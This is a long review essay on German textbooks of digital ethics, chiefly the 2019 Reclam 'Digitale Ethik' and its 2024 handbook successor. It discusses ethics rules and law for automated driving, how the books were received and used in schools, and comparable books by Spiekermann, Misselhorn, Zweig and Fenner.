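The Ethik-Kommission appointed by Germany's transport minister had already rejected this way of choosing in *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), which sets out twenty rules. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. According to rule 8, nobody can program a decision between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond doubt. The editors reach nearly the same conclusion and also use the words "beyond doubt".

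The commission was less strict about numbers. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be defensible. The federal government included this point in its summary of the results that August (Bundesregierung, 2017). The two positions can be reconciled. Before a journey, nobody knows who will be in danger, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest. But once five particular people are in the car's path and one is standing beside it, steering into the one sacrifices him for the others. Critics may reply that the programmers know in advance that their rule will one day have this effect. This objection has some force, which may be why the commission said only that such programming "could be defensible".

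In 2021 the German parliament passed a law on vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore may not program a car to spare someone for being young or having won a prize, though the law does not specify which way the car should go.

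The editors' short list of responsible parties also looks incomplete when compared with the law. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. Under an older rule, the vehicle's keeper is generally liable for damage even when not at fault. This helps the injured person get compensation, but it does not establish who acted wrongly.

### Is the dilemma realistic?

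Many engineers think such stories misdescribe driving. A car's sensors provide data from which software estimates that something is probably a person moving at a certain speed, but they can't detect whether that person has won a Nobel Prize. The car also rarely has exactly two options with certain outcomes. A careful driver slows down beside parked cars because a door might open, and a careful manufacturer fits a second braking system. On this view, the ethical decisions come before an emergency and are less dramatic. They include how fast the car should pass parked cars and how much room it should leave a cyclist if that takes it closer to oncoming traffic.

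The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car supports the objection. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the software had classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The car had only to recognise one person and brake, not choose between two. The case also shows who can be held responsible in practice. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and it was the safety driver, not a programmer, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, having looked away from the road.

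In reply, the editors can say that they meant their story to make readers sensitive to moral conflicts, not to model traffic. Grimm and Mönig likewise treat engineers' use cases as stories that can produce an "aha" moment without moralising, and they want the people involved to learn to make ethical judgements themselves. This was needed, because in March 2019 Fleischer (2019), in *Ethikdiskurse zwischen Fat Man und Drunk Robot*, observed that researchers, developers and politicians were concentrating on whether automated driving was technically, organisationally and legally feasible. A story about two people in front of a car at least makes a class ask what matters besides feasibility.

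The reply is convincing as long as the lesson continues, because a pupil who hears only this story may conclude that the ethics of driverless cars is about whom to kill. Chapter 13 also has sections on designing what is desirable, on surveillance in connected cars, and on responsibility and trust. Grimm and Mönig's guidelines, which came out of a research project on cooperation between driver and car, deal with more ordinary problems, such as the microphone that is present on every journey, whereas few drivers will ever have to choose between two lives. In surveys and interviews, people found the idea of a car that is always listening eerie and unpleasant. Grimm and Mönig suggest a physical button to switch on the voice assistant, and local storage of the recordings. They also ask developers to consider who might want a car's data, including the police, insurers, garages, criminals and deceived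 spouses.

### The book's questions in late 2026

By spring 2025, when the story takes place, the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It added Atlanta that summer. Baidu ran a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt* uses a more modest example of automated road traffic, the partly autonomous shuttle bus, which Grimm and colleagues call a "driving robot" of a sort.

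Grimm and Mönig wrote in 2020 that people would have to agree in advance on how to handle borderline cases if Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, became ready for the market. These services already need such an agreement. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, because they drive themselves only within set areas and conditions, but a passenger in the back seat still cannot take the wheel.

AI has changed more than cars have. Grimm and colleagues recall that in 2018 chatbots were already common in customer service but still simple and limited. By late 2026 AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Chapter 10 asks whether machines are intelligent, and it is now hard to answer that by listing things they cannot do. Grimm and colleagues quote the German Ethics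 Council's 2023 judgement that software far exceeds human abilities in many areas but has nothing analogous to human intelligence. Anyone who still holds this view has to name something other than performance that software lacks.

*Digitale Ethik* argues that artificial systems do not behave, because they make no decisions of the kind that presupposes consciousness, and prefers to say that they "operate". This is a legitimate way to use the words, but it means that nothing an agent does could count against the claim. Most people would say that an agent that compares three plans, rejects two and carries out the third has decided something. Christopher Koska and Michael Reder make a more useful distinction in *Medien – Ethik – Digitalisierung* (2023), edited by Grimm, Pechlaner and Zöllner. Discussing software that could help youth welfare offices protect children, they insist on separating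 calculating, deciding and acting. A program may calculate the risk to a child while a social worker decides whether to visit the family, but an agent can calculate, decide and act before anyone checks.

This also affects the editors' answer about responsibility. Their answer fits a car whose programmer wrote a rule for when to swerve, but much of today's software learns from examples and may contain no line of code about whom to spare. Grimm and colleagues describe chatbots as running on code written by people, but by late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The case for blaming the programmer is therefore becoming weaker, but the company remains a strong candidate for blame because its managers choose what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it.

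In the 2023 volume, Grimm and colleagues had already warned against letting responsibility disappear in this way. They saw a certain nihilism in letting algorithms steer society, and traced it to a denial of responsibility. They quoted the philosopher Nolen Gertz, who compares algorithms to nonhuman bureaucrats that make citizens feel safe from prejudice and politicians feel safe from the accusation of it. They also feared that generative AI would fill the web with cheap and often false articles, on which companies would then train the next models. Trust in the media might suffer. In the survey they cited, the share of Germans who distrusted the media on important matters rose from 9 to 28 per cent between 2008 and 2019, but the share who trusted them also rose, from 29 to 43 per cent.

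In the same volume, Marina Moreno, Adriano Mannino and Nikil Mukerji thought it almost impossible to foresee what would happen if billions of models with superhuman abilities worked on scientific problems, including the improvement of AI itself. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so who can still follow the work and stop it has become a practical question. Anders's attendant could at least see when his machine had jammed. Someone who takes ten minutes to approve a day's work by a team of AI agents may be formally responsible for it, but she has hardly had the chance to judge it by her own reasons.

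## Reception and later use, 2019 to 2026

The text of *Digitale Ethik* probably changed little after 2019, although AI changed a great deal. The book had reached its fourth printing by 2022. The editors describe that printing as *durchgesehen*, a publisher's term meaning checked and corrected but not rewritten.

In the introduction to their 2024 handbook, Grimm and colleagues write that the book went through several printings in quick succession and "evidently" reached its intended readers. They add that the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb), Germany's federal agency for civic education, distributed a licensed edition from 2022. They give no sales figures, and the number of printings is a poor guide to sales because a print run may be a thousand copies or twenty thousand. Reclam also reprinted other books on such subjects, including Catrin Misselhorn's introduction to machine ethics,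 *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), which a library catalogue lists in a fourth edition.

### The civic education edition

The bpb falls under the interior ministry, and its task is to help people understand politics and encourage them to take part. For its book series, it buys special editions of titles that commercial publishers have already released. The German government explained the arrangement in *Kosten, Förderpraxis und Wirksamkeit der Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung* (2026), its answer to a parliamentary question from the far-right party AfD. The bpb's standard order is 2,000 copies, but it accepts between 1,900 and 2,100 because print runs vary slightly.

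If the bpb ordered the usual number of copies of *Digitale Ethik*, the edition was small for a country with more than 30,000 schools. The details of the edition also come from the editors, who list it in the handbook's bibliography as volume 10935 of the bpb's series.

A bpb book usually costs a few euros, well below the normal price. Some of Germany's state agencies for civic education work similarly. Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Hamburg's *Benutzungsordnung 2025* (2025) sets a flat handling fee for some publications. The books themselves are free, and the fee helps to pay for the agency's shop and advisers. A low price matters less for a Reclam paperback, which is already cheap, than for an expensive hardback. The greater benefit was probably that teachers and youth workers who order from the bpb would come across the book.

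The agency had already published on the subject. In 2018 it issued a special edition of *3TH1CS*, a collection of essays on the ethics of the digital age, which includes pieces on robots in care homes, killer robots and moral algorithms for driverless cars. The Reclam book also covers these subjects. *Digitalisierung*, a magazine-sized booklet that Müller-Brehm, Otto and Puntschuh (2020) wrote for the bpb, has a section on digital ethics, which it explains through technological trends.

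The licence is some evidence of the Reclam book's quality, since somebody at the bpb must have thought it sound and useful. The evidence is not strong, because the agency produced more than 1,200 print publications between 2020 and 2025.

### Readers, classrooms and critics

Grimm and colleagues say the book's readers included university teachers who needed a clear introduction for their courses, students of philosophy, social science and economics, and trainee teachers of philosophy and computer science. They say it also reached members of the public who wanted some orientation in a confusing world.

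School pupils are missing from this account, although the book lists older pupils first among its intended readers. The editors may have known their university readers better because they met them at work, and trainee teachers may later have taken the book into schools. But the claim that the book reached its intended readers is least certain for pupils, for whom its teaching aids seem most useful.

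The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, an online portal for German libraries and museums, classifies the paperback as *Lehrmittel* (teaching material), though this doesn't show whether anyone has taught with it.

Schools needed such material. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, introduced a new curriculum for practical philosophy in 2024 that gives much more attention to digital life. For a student project at the University of Bonn, *Digitalität als Themenkomplex im Praktischen Philosophie-Unterricht*, Marlon von Kolzenberg examined two textbooks for Years 7 and 8 written for the old curriculum. Teachers at a local school had complained that their books offered almost nothing on AI. Kolzenberg scored each textbook from 1 to 4 on fifteen criteria. One averaged 1.8 and the other 2.7. Both did worst on AI, and the weaker book received the lowest score on all five AI criteria. Kolzenberg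 calls the method very subjective, but scores this low support the teachers' complaint.

The project has no connection with *Digitale Ethik*, which is too difficult for most thirteen-year-olds. A teacher could still use the book to prepare a lesson, for example by retelling the story of the model and the Nobel laureate in simpler words.

The evidence above concerns the book's circulation and possible uses. No independent review has come to light showing what critics in education, media studies or philosophy thought of it. PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophers, shows no citations of the book, but this is weak evidence that it went uncited, because the archive doesn't list the handbook's quotation from it either.

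### Other German books of 2018 and 2019

*Digitale Ethik* appeared when several German authors were reaching a wide public with books on related subjects. Grimm and colleagues mention Sarah Spiekermann, Catrin Misselhorn and Katharina Zweig among them.

Spiekermann wrote her own *Digitale Ethik* to persuade general readers. She argues that technology has turned people into passive recipients and that the profits of IT companies should no longer drive digitalisation. In her view, the value technology can create lies in contentment, friendship and knowledge. Digitalcourage, a German campaign group for digital rights, sells Spiekermann's book in its online shop. The Stuttgart editors share many of her concerns, and Grimm is at least as critical of the big companies in her Prometheus story. But their book is a textbook and is easier to use a chapter at a time.

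Misselhorn asks the narrower questions of whether machines can act morally and whether people should build machines that do, and she tests her answers on care robots, weapons and driverless cars. She allows that a machine could act morally in a limited, functional sense without being responsible for what it does. Her position is more useful to engineers than the Reclam editors' view that machines only "operate", because it lets them ask which moral considerations a care robot should take into account before anyone settles whether it is conscious. Beginners would probably find the Reclam book easier than hers, which suits readers ready for a sustained philosophical argument.

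In *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An Algorithm Has No Tact"), Zweig, a computer scientist in Kaiserslautern, explains to lay readers how software learns from data and where it goes wrong, for instance when it predicts which offenders will reoffend. Readers of *Digitale Ethik* need this knowledge too, because it is hard to judge who is responsible for a bad prediction without some idea of how the software made it.

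Of the four, the Reclam book is the shortest and covers the most topics. It is the only one that introduces pupils to topics ranging from cyberbullying and video games to robots and work, but it has to cover each briefly.

### The handbook of 2024

The editors acknowledged this limitation in 2024, when they called the contents of the small paperback only "the tip of the iceberg". Grimm and Zöllner had begun planning a reference work in 2021 with Kai Erik Trost, who replaced Keber as the third editor. They thought it was the right time because digital ethics had become an established academic subject, with textbooks and several neighbouring fields such as robot ethics and AI ethics. They decided to bring these approaches together instead of dividing the field further.

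Nomos published the result, a 661-page book also called *Digitale Ethik*, at 69 euros. An introduction and Capurro's preface precede 49 articles in five parts, on theories, values, public debates, technologies and fields of practice. More than fifty people wrote for it. The editors intended it for researchers, students and people who pass knowledge on, such as schoolteachers. They hope to teach a kind of ethical literacy, the ability to recognise a moral conflict in digital life and find a suitable way to act.

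The handbook covers more subjects than the Reclam paperback, but its articles are not always much longer. Automated driving takes up 13 small pages in the paperback and 12 larger ones in the handbook, in an article by Armin Grunwald, who studies the social effects of technology. Most of the extra space goes to new subjects, including friendship, influencers, pornography, religion, nursing care and robots in space. Misselhorn contributed an article on artificial morality and machine ethics.

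The addition of sustainability is particularly welcome because none of the paperback's fourteen chapters is about the environment, although the Stuttgart institute had named electronic waste among its concerns when it opened. Articles on business models and digital capitalism also give more attention to the companies and economic conditions behind the technology. Grimm and colleagues use surveillance to show why this matters. A company first records individuals' behaviour. If enough people come to accept the practice, it becomes a social norm that can shape how they act and see the world.

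The editors also wanted to avoid an exclusively Western view, so they included articles on Confucian, Zen Buddhist and Latin American approaches. These articles add some detail to the 2019 book's claim that values vary with culture. Many Confucian thinkers, for example, start from roles and relationships, such as parent and child, whereas a European lawyer might start from individual rights. Someone who starts from relationships may worry less about who owns the talking doll's recording than about how secret listening affects a child's trust in her parents.

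Three articles out of 49 are still only a beginning. Zöllner wrote both the Confucian and the Zen Buddhist ones, and there is none on African, Indian or Islamic ethics. The editors frankly explain that they had to decide whether they could realistically invite authors from outside the German-speaking world and have their work translated. They describe the book as a compromise between what they wanted and what was possible with the available pages and the authors who delivered. The publisher's flyer advertises "trans- and posthuman approaches", but the book has no article under that title, so perhaps this was one of the plans that failed.

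Nomos, the handbook's publisher, calls it a milestone and the new standard work. It is clearly better than the paperback for teachers who want to look up a concept or follow the literature. But few pupils will buy it at 69 euros, and it has not replaced the paperback as a first book on the subject.

Zöllner, one of the book's editors, evidently also thought that digital ethics needed a more critical approach. In *Paradoxien des digitalen Wandels* (2024), he and Christoph Böhm review existing concepts of digital ethics and lay the groundwork for one that goes deeper into the digital economy, the design of technology and its place in everyday life. They may or may not have had the Reclam book in mind.

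### Fenner's introduction of 2025

The most substantial newer rival is *Digitale Ethik* by Dagmar Fenner, who teaches philosophy at the University of Basel. UTB, a publisher of university textbooks, released the 585-page introduction in May 2025. Fenner first clarifies basic concepts and guiding ideas such as freedom, justice and privacy. One large part then covers digital media, with chapters on fake news, hate speech and whether the internet helps or endangers democracy. The other covers AI, including discrimination by algorithms, surveillance and robots.

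The two books differ most in scale on robots, work and driving. The Reclam book covers all three in 48 small pages, while Fenner devotes over a hundred to robots and virtual agents alone. She also discusses generative AI, which hardly anyone outside the field had heard of when the Stuttgart editors were writing.

Fenner also differs from the Stuttgart editors in method. They start from a story, while she sets out arguments for and against a position and weighs them within a single system. This should help readers who have noticed that two ethical perspectives conflict and want to know what to do about it. But a beginner may get lost in the detail before seeing why the question matters, which a good story can show in a page.

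Reviews of Fenner's book are easy to find, unlike those of the Reclam book. A reviewer in the philosophy magazine *der blaue reiter* wrote that she succeeds very well in her aim of giving this complicated field a consistent structure. Marcel Remme, writing for the review site lehrerbibliothek in September 2025, recommended the book to readers who want a scholarly and comprehensive account with attention to teaching. Both judgements come from a bookseller's selection of quotations, which can be expected to favour praise. Teachers can find the complete book on meinUnterricht, a German platform for teaching materials.

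In December 2025, UTB added a shorter textbook, Behrendt's 300-page *Ethik der Digitalisierung* (2025). It examines how systems that predict and decide affect discrimination, privacy and autonomy, and whether such systems can act morally or bear responsibility. University teachers choosing a course book now have two recent alternatives to the 2019 paperback. For schools, the paperback's short chapters and low price are still advantages.

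### What the editors did next

Grimm edits *Medienethik*, a Steiner Verlag series on ethical questions in media and digital society that is also called *Digitale Ethik*. By 2024 it had more than twenty volumes. The Stuttgart institute also holds a yearly conference, IDEepolis. Zöllner remained at Stuttgart Media University and wrote about digital diplomacy for the handbook, in addition to his articles on Asian ethics.

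Grimm, Keber and Zöllner later founded a series on data, law and digital ethics with Stefan Brink and Clarissa Henning. Its first volume, by Brink and colleagues, appeared in 2024.

In July 2023 Keber became Baden-Württemberg's commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, an office Brink had held before him. He supervises how companies and public authorities in the state handle personal data. His authority would cover a credit agency there that, as in Grimm's example, gives people lower scores because it has little data on them. He can investigate complaints, fine companies and order them to stop using data unlawfully.
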